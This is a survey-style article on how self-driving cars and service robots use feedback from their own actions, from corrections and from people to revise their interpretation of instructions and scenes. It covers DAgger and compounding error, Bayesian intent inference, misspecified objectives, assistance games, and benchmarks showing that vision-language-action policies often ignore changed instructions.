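# Feedback Between Understanding and Action in Self-Driving Cars and Service Robots, and Whether It Makes Them More Reliable

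## What does it mean to close the loop between understanding and action?

A service robot fetches, carries, cleans or delivers, often in response to a request in ordinary speech. A self-driving car takes passengers along a route among other road users. In both machines, software interprets what a person wants or what the surroundings contain, selects an action that fits that interpretation, and sends commands to motors. Engineers call this a closed loop if the results of each action influence the next one, and an open loop if they do not. Behavioural feedback is the information that the machine's actions produce: their outcomes, people's reactions to them, and corrections.

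Closing the loop around movement is routine. A motor controller compares a joint's angle with the commanded angle many times a second and reduces the difference. It does this equally well when the arm is moving toward the wrong object. Closing the loop around understanding takes more, because the result of an action has to change how the system represents the request or the scene.

### From a request to a movement, and back

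Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot, "bring me the cup". A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a parser splits the text into an action, an object and a recipient. The software then links "the cup" to one of the objects in the camera image, a step known as grounding. A planner breaks the errand into driving to the counter, grasping the cup, driving back and handing it over. Motion software computes the joint movements, the motors carry them out, and the cameras deliver new images.

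Howard, Stump and colleagues (2022), in *An Intelligence Architecture for Grounded Language Communication with Field Robots*, built such a chain for three ground vehicles in a US Army research programme. The perception, language and planning modules share a central world model, which stores objects with their properties and positions. Information can return to the world model by several routes. When a phrase fits more than one object, the language module generates a question to distinguish them, then merges the person's answer with the original instruction. Another module has the robot handle an object to find out whether it is full or empty, and combines the result with the camera data. In the example of the cup on the counter, either route could change which cup the robot brings.

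The cup may also be out of sight. Walter, Patki and colleagues, in *Language Understanding for Field and Service Robots in a Priori Unknown Environments*, gave a robot the instruction to pick up "the ball inside the box" in a place for which it had no map. Their software treats the sentence as a kind of sensor reading. Since the speaker mentions a box with a ball in it, there probably is one, and the software generates many possible maps with boxes in different places. It scores a path by multiplying three probabilities and summing the product over all the maps and behaviours:

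p(path | behaviour, map) × p(behaviour | words, map) × p(map | words, observations, distance travelled)

New observations enter only the last term. But the middle term, which represents the meaning of the instruction, depends on the map, so an observation that changes the map also changes what the robot sets out to do. In the test, the robot drove towards a hypothetical box, came across real boxes without a ball, and found nothing at some of the places where it had hypothesized boxes. The instruction stayed the same, but each time the software revised the map and the location the instruction referred to, until the robot observed a box containing a ball 563 seconds into the test.

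A robot's gripper reading may not show whether it is holding an object. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose language models control a two-armed robot to stack bowls. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper read 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 whether it held a bowl or had closed on nothing, and only lifting showed which was the case. The five stronger models consistently made this check and finished the task in at least 70% of trials. The four weaker ones often regrasped bowls they already held and finished in at most 25%. They were also worse at pinching the wall, so the check doesn't account for the whole difference.

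Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped vehicle with flashing lights. It might be a delivery van, an ambulance at a crash or a school bus, each of which calls for a different response. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical chain of modules that handles such a scene. Perception classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each will go over the next several seconds, planning computes a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

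A car cannot work out what the lights mean from geometry alone. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a technical post by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lane beside it may be clear, but the car should still take another route or turn round. Sound can help too. Waymo (2017) described microphones that estimate where a siren is coming from, so the car can pull over for an ambulance behind it but yield at a junction to one ahead.

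As the car slows, its sensors may get a better angle, the stopped vehicle may pull away, or a police officer may wave traffic through. Any of these can overturn the car's first interpretation of the scene. The new interpretation can also be worse than the first. According to a recall notice quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a Waymo car that had yielded to a school bus could drive on because its software concluded that the car was in the bus's way.

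### A chain of modules or a single network

The modular chain lets engineers debug, improve and replace each part separately, but its weakness is the connections between parts. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) reports that errors accumulate from module to module. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning. A world model gives the system a definite place to record the result of an action, but the result can reach it only along paths that an engineer has provided. If perception passes on "van" and drops the less likely "ambulance", the planner cannot recover the second possibility.

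The alternative for robots is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a policy (a function that turns observations and instructions into actions) built on a network that already relates images to text. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues reserve the name for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes a language model that only selects from a set of ready-made skills. One well-known VLA model, π0, computes actions in blocks, at rates of up to 50 actions a second. If the robot carries out a block without consulting new images, it runs open loop until the block ends. The model computes the next block from new images and the same instruction, so each block is in effect a new interpretation of the request. In the plainest form of this design, though, the system keeps no explicit record of which object "the cup" refers to, so a person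 has nothing to inspect or correct.

Many working systems mix the two. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's move from many specialised models to a few large ones, with a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A fast network handles immediate control, while a slower vision-language model supplies hints about unusual scenes. Waymo presents this as safer than a single end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that this criticism of end-to-end networks is aimed at competitors, so it is partly a sales argument.

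Robotics laboratories are trying similar divisions of labour. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a hybrid in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can change the target, while π0.5, the successor to π0, supplied the motion for 85.6% of control steps over 50 runs. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped the specialised policy and let Astra choose every movement target. Astra averaged 22.48% success on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of all 40 published policies, though it was given written task descriptions that those policies lacked. It did well on tasks that mainly tested understanding but badly on those that required precision.

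Policies of either design learn mostly by imitation, by reinforcement, or by one followed by the other. In imitation learning, people drive the car or operate the arm while the system records them, and the network learns to predict what the person did in each situation. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that this produces natural, competent driving in common situations but leaves gaps in rare ones, where examples are few and people behave inconsistently. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

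For cars, much of that trial and error takes place in simulation, which can also be open-loop or closed-loop. Waymo points out that if the simulator only replays a recording, the other cars carry on regardless of what the simulated car does. In a closed-loop simulation, they react when it brakes or swerves, so the policy can learn from the consequences.

Robots could revise a plan after a surprise long before these networks existed. Symbolic planners listed the expected effects of each action, and a robot could compute a new plan when an observation contradicted the list. Early language programs, such as Terry Winograd's of 1971, used hand-written links between words and symbols. Later semantic parsers, which translate sentences into logical expressions, learned from data. Kawaharazuka and colleagues trace the VLA line from CLIPort through Google's RT-1 and RT-2 to the open-source OpenVLA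 and then π0. RT-1 learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks, and RT-2 added knowledge from web images and text.

### Seconds, minutes and months

What feedback can change depends on how quickly it arrives. Within a task, over seconds, it can change the policy's inputs or the estimate of the scene the policy is working from, but not its trained parameters. The lifted bowl is one example. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) provides another. The success rate of its system, RoboDawn, on RoboDojo rose from 23.7% to 35.7%, without any demonstration, when a larger command budget gave it more turns to act and look again. The paper attributes the gain to recovery from failures. However, more turns also allow more attempts at the same grasp, so the figure does not show how often the system revised its understanding of the task.

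Over minutes, a person can join the loop by answering a robot's question, such as which cup is meant, or by correcting it verbally. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) had someone watch a failed run and write a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". Software converted the sentence into a brief adjustment of the policy's movements. On a real arm whose base the team had moved, writing the sentence took 40 to 80 seconds, and the robot reused it in all ten trials of a run. The correction did not retrain the policy, however, and a new task needed a new sentence. A driverless car can get remote assistance from staff who answer its queries or suggest a course but do not steer it directly.

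Retraining changes the parameters and takes days to months. In the cycle Waymo describes, an automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained software goes through simulation and a safety review before release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) mentions twelve acceptance criteria for safety-relevant updates. Waymo (2024) also credits emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix with helping to refine how its cars detect sirens and respond to hand signals. An update can reach every car in the fleet, including those that never encountered the situation that prompted it, but it comes too late to help the car that was in that situation.

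### Interpretation errors and execution errors

A machine makes an interpretation error when it misinterprets what a person asked for or what the scene contains. It makes an execution error when its interpretation is right but it carries out the action badly. A kitchen robot asked for the cup makes an interpretation error if it brings the bowl, and an execution error if it reaches for the cup but closes its gripper two centimetres short. A self-driving car makes an interpretation error if it treats an ambulance at a crash as a parked van, and an execution error if it identifies the ambulance and plans to stop well behind it but brakes too late.

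How common each kind of failure is depends heavily on the test. Kwon and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, and π0.5 on 90 simulated household tasks outside their fine-tuning data, and one annotator labelled every instruction on which a model failed at least once. For both models, 72% of these instructions were labelled as interpretation failures. Sometimes the policy misread a phrase, as when it took "the middle bowl" to mean the one in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row on the table. Sometimes it picked the wrong object, as when it was asked for the milk and took the can. In 23% of OpenVLA-OFT's failing instructions and 22% of π0.5's, the arm reached the right target but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force. In the few remaining cases, the policy did not go on to the second step of a task.

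*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) found the reverse on a cheap, imprecise real arm, where unstable execution was the main source of failure. Each policy had been fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations of every task, so the instructions were familiar and the difficulty came from the hardware. Kwon and colleagues tested unfamiliar instructions in a simulator. Improving a model can also change which kind of failure is most common. In one test in *APT* (2026), which presents a new training method for VLA models, all 20 of π0.5's failures concerned language, while the failures that remained under the new method were mostly physical.

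Some runs contain both errors. For example, a cup slips from the gripper and the robot continues to the table as though it were still holding the cup. Yu and Qiu class such a run as semantic because the policy continues from a false assumption about the scene. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) assigns each failed run to its earliest causal error, which here would be the slip. That rule is better for identifying what started the failure. For a study of feedback, the later error matters at least as much, because a camera image of the cup on the floor could have corrected the false assumption and sent the robot back.

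A robot can misinterpret an instruction without appearing to fail. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark, found that models often directed stable, collision-free grasps at objects that merely resembled the one in the instruction. Whether such a run counts as a success depends on the success label, which is a person's or a model's judgement of whether the robot achieved the task. A check that the gripper holds something, that the arm hit nothing and that an object reached the table would pass a robot that delivered the wrong cup, and feedback limited to those signals could not expose the mistake.

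Yu and Qiu observed that a policy can also complete a task about colours or positions without learning the distinction the instruction was meant to test, by relying on visual habits that happen to work in that setting. Leet and colleagues had a separate judge, an instance of GPT-6 Astra, grade each trial from video, so the controlling model did not grade itself. The grade still depends on how well the judge interprets the instruction and the scene. If the judge passes a wrong delivery and the run is added to the training data as a success, the next version of the policy learns to repeat the error.

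## Why should feedback improve reliability, and which errors can it not reveal?

A policy trained by imitation learns only from the situations its teachers encountered. If a robot arm drifts two centimetres off the usual path to a cup, it sees the cup from an angle that no demonstration covers. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it further off the path. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast such errors can add up. Their result is still the usual theoretical argument for giving a robot feedback on its own behaviour.

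### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (completely wrong). In the situations an expert meets, the policy disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε per step, which makes εT expected mistakes over the run. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the policy somewhere so unfamiliar that every remaining step also goes wrong, so each mistake can cost up to T. Multiplying the two gives a limit on how much worse than the expert the policy can do:

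extra cost ≤ εT²

For ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the limit is 0.001 × 500² = 250 steps, or half the run, for a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. A policy reaches this limit if all its disagreement falls on the first step, because it then goes wrong immediately in half of its runs and loses all 500 steps in each. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run and the policy still never recovers, the expected loss is about 107 steps.

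More demonstrations of the same kind do little about this, because they contain few mistakes to recover from. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the data differently. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. An expert performs the task, and the policy trains on the recorded situations and actions.
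2. The policy performs the task itself, while the software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The software adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take some actions, because a poorly trained policy ends up in situations that a better one would never reach.

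The error rate ε now refers to situations that the policy itself brings about. The analysis needs one more quantity, u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine a run in which the expert does everything, and hand it over to the policy one step at a time from the beginning. Each handover adds cost only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step, and then at most u. After T handovers:

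extra cost ≤ uεT

With the same numbers, this limit is 0.5u. If the expert could recover from any mistake in one step, u would be 1 and the limit 0.5. If recovery took ten steps, the limit would be 5. But if the robot drops a glass on a stone floor, no expert can recover, so u can approach 500 and the limit 250. The comparison also somewhat favors DAgger, because a policy will probably make more errors in the untidy situations it creates than in the expert's, so its ε may well be higher than 0.001. DAgger's guarantee also requires more training rounds as uT grows, roughly in proportion.

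Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, since the laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap in each, the kart never fell. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that began its jumps well before each obstacle. A policy that only imitated it often got stuck right against an obstacle, where the expert never was. DAgger fixed this by collecting the expert's labels in those positions. The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, a wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input, so errors have less opportunity to compound.

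### Is compounding error really the problem?

Later theorists dispute how much of the gap between εT² and uεT is fundamental. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which scores the probability a policy gave to the expert's action, not just whether its choice matched. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the policy uses one set of parameters for all time steps, the policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with T. Under those conditions, querying the expert during training brings no general improvement. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to the length of the task, imitation did no worse on longer tasks.

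The proof assumes that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A robot with a fixed camera and a memory of two images can hardly meet that condition when it imitates a person. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with policies that observe only part of the state, plain imitation's shortfall grew strongly with task length, while DAgger's grew less. The results suggest that the main cause was the policy's inability to represent the expert rather than a shortage of data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) drops the assumption that the expert's feedback is free of noise and also finds an advantage in training on the learner's own behaviour. So there is still a case for corrections, but it depends more on the imperfections of real policies and teachers than the original bound suggests.

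Similarly, new camera images help a robot only if it has enough context to interpret them. Many robot policies do better when they carry out several movements before looking again. Researchers have usually explained this by compounding error, since fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that the demonstrators' memory was a stronger cause. For example, a person may pause before the next movement, and a policy given only the last two images cannot determine how long the pause has lasted. The team trained policies on demonstrations from automated experts, some with memory and some without. When the expert had no memory, success was highest if the policy looked again after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding error, including a variant of DAgger, had a much smaller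 effect. Policies given a long enough history also did best with the most frequent feedback.

Human experts find DAgger's third step awkward as well. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for a person to give good corrections. In the variant HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over, with instructions to correct the system whenever it enters an unsafe state and return control once it is safe again. Operators of robot fleets collect many such interventions. However, a robot that smoothly carries the wrong cup across the kitchen is not in an unsafe state, so an expert who follows these instructions has no reason to intervene.

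### Intent as a hidden variable

In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for every situation, so the theory doesn't need to cover what the expert wants. But a household robot often can't tell which cup its user wants, and the user may say only "no". Researchers therefore treat the user's intent as a hidden variable. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate and updates these probabilities after every signal using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the signal if that candidate were right, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

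Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its user meaning the red cup and 0.4 to the blue one. As it reaches for the red cup, the user says "no". The probability of this response is 0.05 if the user meant red, perhaps after a change of mind, and 0.9 if the user meant blue.

| Cup the user meant | Before | Probability of "no" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
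| Blue | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

One word reversed the robot's belief because that word is 18 times as likely under one reading as under the other. Silence from a user who was watching would also have been evidence, raising the probability of red to about 0.93. If the user had left the room, they would have been silent whichever cup they meant, so the robot should learn nothing from the silence.

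If the robot then completes the grasp, its gripper signals success with a probability of, say, 0.95 for either cup, whichever one the user wanted. Multiplying the earlier probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 by 0.95 gives 0.57 and 0.38, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. A hundred more successful grasps would not change these probabilities. Feedback can correct an error only if the error changes the signal, and choosing the wrong cup does not change this one. The signal is still strong evidence about execution, because it distinguishes a gripper that holds a cup from one that has closed on air.

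This applies to an expert's labels too. If the two cups stand side by side, the correct movement toward either is almost the same until the last few centimetres. Labels from the first part of the reach can make the arm's motion more accurate, but they contain little information about which cup to pick up.

### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose the user wanted a glass on the shelf behind the cups, an object the robot never considered. When the robot reaches for the red cup, the user says "no". The calculation is the same as in the table, so the robot becomes 92% confident in the blue cup, which is also wrong. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the candidates on the list, so evidence against one cup raises the probability of the other.

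The robot then reaches for the blue cup and hears "no" again. If the probabilities are the same with the colours exchanged, the second "no" cancels the first, and the robot is back at 0.6 for red. It could keep alternating between the cups until the user lost patience. Adding a third candidate, "something else", would break the cycle. If this candidate starts at 0.1, with the rest shared between the cups as before, and a user who wants something else says "no" with probability 0.9 each time, two refusals raise it to about 0.67. The robot would then have good reason to ask what the user wants.

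Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this problem with a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In their example, a person pushes the arm away because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot does not represent distance from people, but it tracks height above the table, and the push happens to lower the arm a little. With a standard learning method, the robot infers that she wants the arm closer to the table and changes the rest of the movement accordingly.

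Their remedy is to estimate how well the robot's known objectives explain a push before learning from it. The method assumes that people don't waste effort. If the person wanted the arm lower, she would push straight down, and if she pushed mostly sideways, a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far. The robot expresses its confidence as a number β. In the version that Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) present in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the estimate is

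β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push (this u has nothing to do with the cost of recovery in DAgger), u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight the model gives to effort. If the actual push is close to the gentlest one, β is large. If it is much harder, β is small, which suggests that the person was after something else. The robot then adjusts the weights it gives to its objectives:

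new weights = old weights − α × q × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Here α is the size of the learning step, and q depends on the probability that the known features explain the push. Earlier methods in effect set q to 1 for every push. If q is close to 0, the robot keeps its previous weights. In the full Bayesian version, a β of zero for every objective makes the human input equally likely under all of them, so the robot's beliefs stay at the prior. The gripper signal also left the belief about the cups unchanged, but in this case the robot has also learned that its list may be incomplete.

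Twelve people tried the method on four tasks in which a robot arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had a feature for what they were trying to correct in only two of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the robot's movement ended up significantly closer to the intended one than with the standard method. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference. The participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. The method reduces wrong learning when a feature is missing, but it doesn't teach the robot that feature.

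How a robot should respond to a push it cannot explain depends on the setting. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask, and that an assistive robot could discard the correction and carry on. The second option seems risky in their example, where the person is pushing the arm away from her body. An unexplained push gives the robot some reason to slow down, even if it cannot learn from the push.

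The method can also miss the problem. In one experiment, people guided the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. Some of the paths also stayed away from a laptop on the table, which the robot did have a feature for, and it became confident that the laptop was the reason. A larger set of hypotheses makes such coincidences more common, because one of them will nearly always fit a single demonstration. More varied evidence should help, since a wrong hypothesis that fits one correction is less likely to fit ten. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, found that people conveyed their objective best when the robot learned from their corrections as a sequence instead of separately.

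### Inverse reward design and assistance games

Engineers can misstate what they want just as users can. They usually adjust a reward function by trial and error until the robot behaves well. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that this guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward an engineer wrote as evidence about the true one. It assumes the written reward leads to roughly the right behaviour in the environments the engineer had in mind, but leaves open what the engineer would want elsewhere.

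For example, an engineer might develop a cleaning robot in rooms with bare floors and write a reward that has no term for rugs. An engineer who cares about rugs and one who doesn't would probably have written the same reward, so the omission isn't evidence that damaging rugs is acceptable, and the robot should keep its prior belief about them. A robot that took the reward literally would treat rugs as worthless. Mindermann and colleagues extend this method by having the robot ask the designer to choose between candidate reward functions, selecting the comparisons likely to reveal the most. In test environments, this did substantially better than the original method.

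An assistance game extends the idea from a single statement to a whole interaction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human observes the parameters that determine it. The robot has to infer them from what the human does. A "no" therefore helps the robot by improving its estimate of the payoff that both are trying to maximize. The human also has a reason to act informatively, for instance by exaggerating the gesture when pointing at the glass, and the robot can take into account that the gesture was meant to inform it. Bobu and colleagues instead assume that people give corrections without considering how the robot will interpret them.

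Planning while uncertain about a person's goal takes a lot of computation. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible human goals. It scaled the approach to a building game similar to Minecraft with about 10^400 possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that exact planning over the robot's beliefs is still too slow while the robot is running, and offers a fast solution for problems in which a single exchange can settle the uncertainty. For repeated interactions, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that come close to 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best achievable result over time. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

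The main objection to inverse reward design and assistance games is that both need a good model of how people behave, which faster planning would not provide. The kitchen robot inferred that the user wanted the blue cup by assuming that the probability of hearing "no" was 0.05 if the user wanted the red cup and 0.9 if the user wanted the blue one. Suppose this user also says "no" whenever the arm moves too fast for comfort, so that the true probability for the red cup is 0.45. The correct belief in the blue cup would then be 0.57, but the robot would still calculate 0.92 and change a correct plan because of a complaint about its speed. Similarly, a reward function that the engineer had copied from another product would be weak evidence of what the engineer wanted, even on bare floors.

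In the experiments with the arm, the robot treated sensible demonstrations as noise. It measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point of the path, so the ideal demonstration dropped the cup to table height at once and kept it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them, and the robot needed several of these demonstrations to identify the objective. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β can mean either that the right objective is missing or that the model of the person is wrong, and that their method cannot tell which.

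When several people use a robot, the model also has to cover their motives towards one another. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that people who share a robot may have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences. Someone who slightly prefers a warm room might object strongly to every lower setting, so that a robot balancing the household's wishes ends up closer to that person's choice. The robot would then receive plenty of feedback, but it would be a poor guide to how much this person wants a warm room.

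## Do robots act on the words they are given?

In the two-cup example, the word "no" reversed the robot's belief because its designers had specified how likely a user was to say it under each interpretation. A VLA model contains no such calculation. The network receives the instruction together with the camera images, and training determines how much the instruction affects the movement. If the images are enough to predict what the demonstrator did, the network can reach a low training error without using the instruction.

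### When the scene gives the task away

An operator who records demonstrations usually repeats one task many times in one scene, so a cabinet in the image nearly always goes with "open the cabinet". A policy can then learn to open cabinets on sight, which researchers call a vision shortcut. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as an inequality from information theory:

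I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The left side measures how closely actions depend on instructions within a given scene, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who can see only the scene. Suppose 95% of the demonstrations in one kitchen show the robot fetching the cup and 5% show it fetching the bowl. The right side is then 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two requests were equally common. A policy that always fetches the cup would score 95% in a test with the same mix. If nobody asked for the bowl, the right side would be zero, and the policy could not learn from the data to respond differently to different requests in that kitchen.

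Lian and colleagues trained a VLA model without instructions to see how well it could still perform tasks. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, against 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated household tasks. In three of LIBERO's four parts, each scene has only one task, and the model without instructions scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. In the fourth part, LIBERO Goal, several tasks share a scene, so the robot might have to put the same bowl in the drawer or on the stove. Here the model scored 9.8% without instructions, against 97.4% with them.

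These numbers are better evidence about the tests than about normally trained models. A policy can do well on most of these tasks without instructions, but one that receives them may still have learned to use them. On SimplerEnv, a benchmark that simulates scenes from real-robot datasets, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the standard model reached 55.2%. Lian and colleagues treat the failure of the model without instructions as their key evidence for the vision shortcut, but the gap between the two models suggests that instructions made a considerable difference there.

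### The same scene with a different request

A more direct test is to keep the scene and change the request. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a test, LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), from LIBERO's scenes. Each of its 50 tasks is a new but feasible instruction for a familiar layout. Some ask for an object that was only part of the background during training, and others for an object the policy never saw in fine-tuning. The team ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the robot completed the new task or carried out the scene's old one. They also ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

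| Model | Ordinary tasks | Ordinary tasks, no instruction | New request: did the new task | New request: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT almost never carried out the new instruction. π0.5 did better, but it completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one. The scores without an instruction may understate what these policies can do from images alone, because a missing instruction is an unfamiliar input.

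Some of the failures were probably execution errors, since the policies had little or no practice in grasping these objects in these places. Fang and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object. With π0.5 it did so in 30.8% of runs, so the model often found the right object and then failed to finish the task. The team also removed the old task's object from one group of scenes. Averaged over the three models, the gripper then touched the requested object in 64.4% of runs, up from 39.0%, and completion doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. The instructions were the same, so the old object had evidently been drawing the arm away, though the robots still failed in most runs without it.

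The same thing happened on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues placed three identical cups in a row and gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of picking up the middle one, but only one each for the left and right cups. The arm went for the middle cup in eight of ten runs when asked for the left one, and in seven of ten when asked for the right one. In another scene, the policy had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When asked for only the apple, it often added the banana too.

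### When the words trigger a memorised movement

A policy can also respond strongly to the words without checking them against the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task in which the robot must grasp one of two objects, one higher than the other. The instruction identifies the target by its position or colour, and the test pairs familiar instructions with unfamiliar layouts. Every object and location had appeared in training, so the movements were not new. This table shows the percentage of the time each model went for the correct object. Random guessing would score 50%.

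| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6, a model from the chip company Nvidia, took the wrong object for both colours. The words did affect its movements, because a policy that ignored the colour and always took the same object would have been right for one colour. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward reach, and the arm still reached down when the red object was at the top. The same link between word and movement could explain the model's perfect scores for "top" and "bottom", because "bottom" calls for a downward reach in any layout.

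Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction was. π0.5 stayed closer to chance and often stopped early. One hypothesis is that the word and the image prompted movements in opposite directions, which cancelled out.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, looked for the cause of such failures inside the network. They ran six VLA models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the requested object with another, five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. The swap could not show whether the scene or the instruction was responsible, because both were associated with the same location.

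The team therefore left the scene as it was and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the location of the scene's original task. π0 and its variant π0-FAST went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene, although the object was now somewhere else, and π0.5 did the same in most runs. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut.

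π0.5 did register where the object was. Neural networks of this kind assign weights, known as attention, to the parts of an image while processing a word. When the team moved a wine bottle, the share of attention that the object's name directed to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. The instruction can then influence the movement by two routes. It can change how the network processes the image, which in turn guides the arm, or it can act on the movement directly.

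By a stricter count than the one that gave 42, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route instead raised it to 64. So the network was using the object's true position, but the direct route usually overrode it. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 runs even with the direct route blocked. A benchmark that leaves every object in its usual place cannot reveal this conflict, because both routes direct the robot to the same spot.

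Fang and colleagues attribute π0.5's failures mainly to the scene, while Zhang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the instruction. Part of this disagreement may come from how they measured the failures. If the instruction sent the arm to a memorised location and the old task's object happened to be there, Fang and colleagues would have counted the run as a return to the old task. Fang and colleagues also requested objects that had never been targets in training. The policy had no memorised movement for these objects, so the scene's usual task may have had the strongest influence.

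### Decision invariance and decision sensitivity

A robot should keep its action when only the wording of an instruction changes and revise it when the task changes. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) define a measure for each of these behaviors in *One Word, Different Action*. Let s be the physical situation, x the instruction and a*(x, s) the correct action.

- **Decision invariance:** x⁺ is a rewording of x with the same meaning, so a*(x⁺, s) = a*(x, s). The robot passes if it chooses this action both times.
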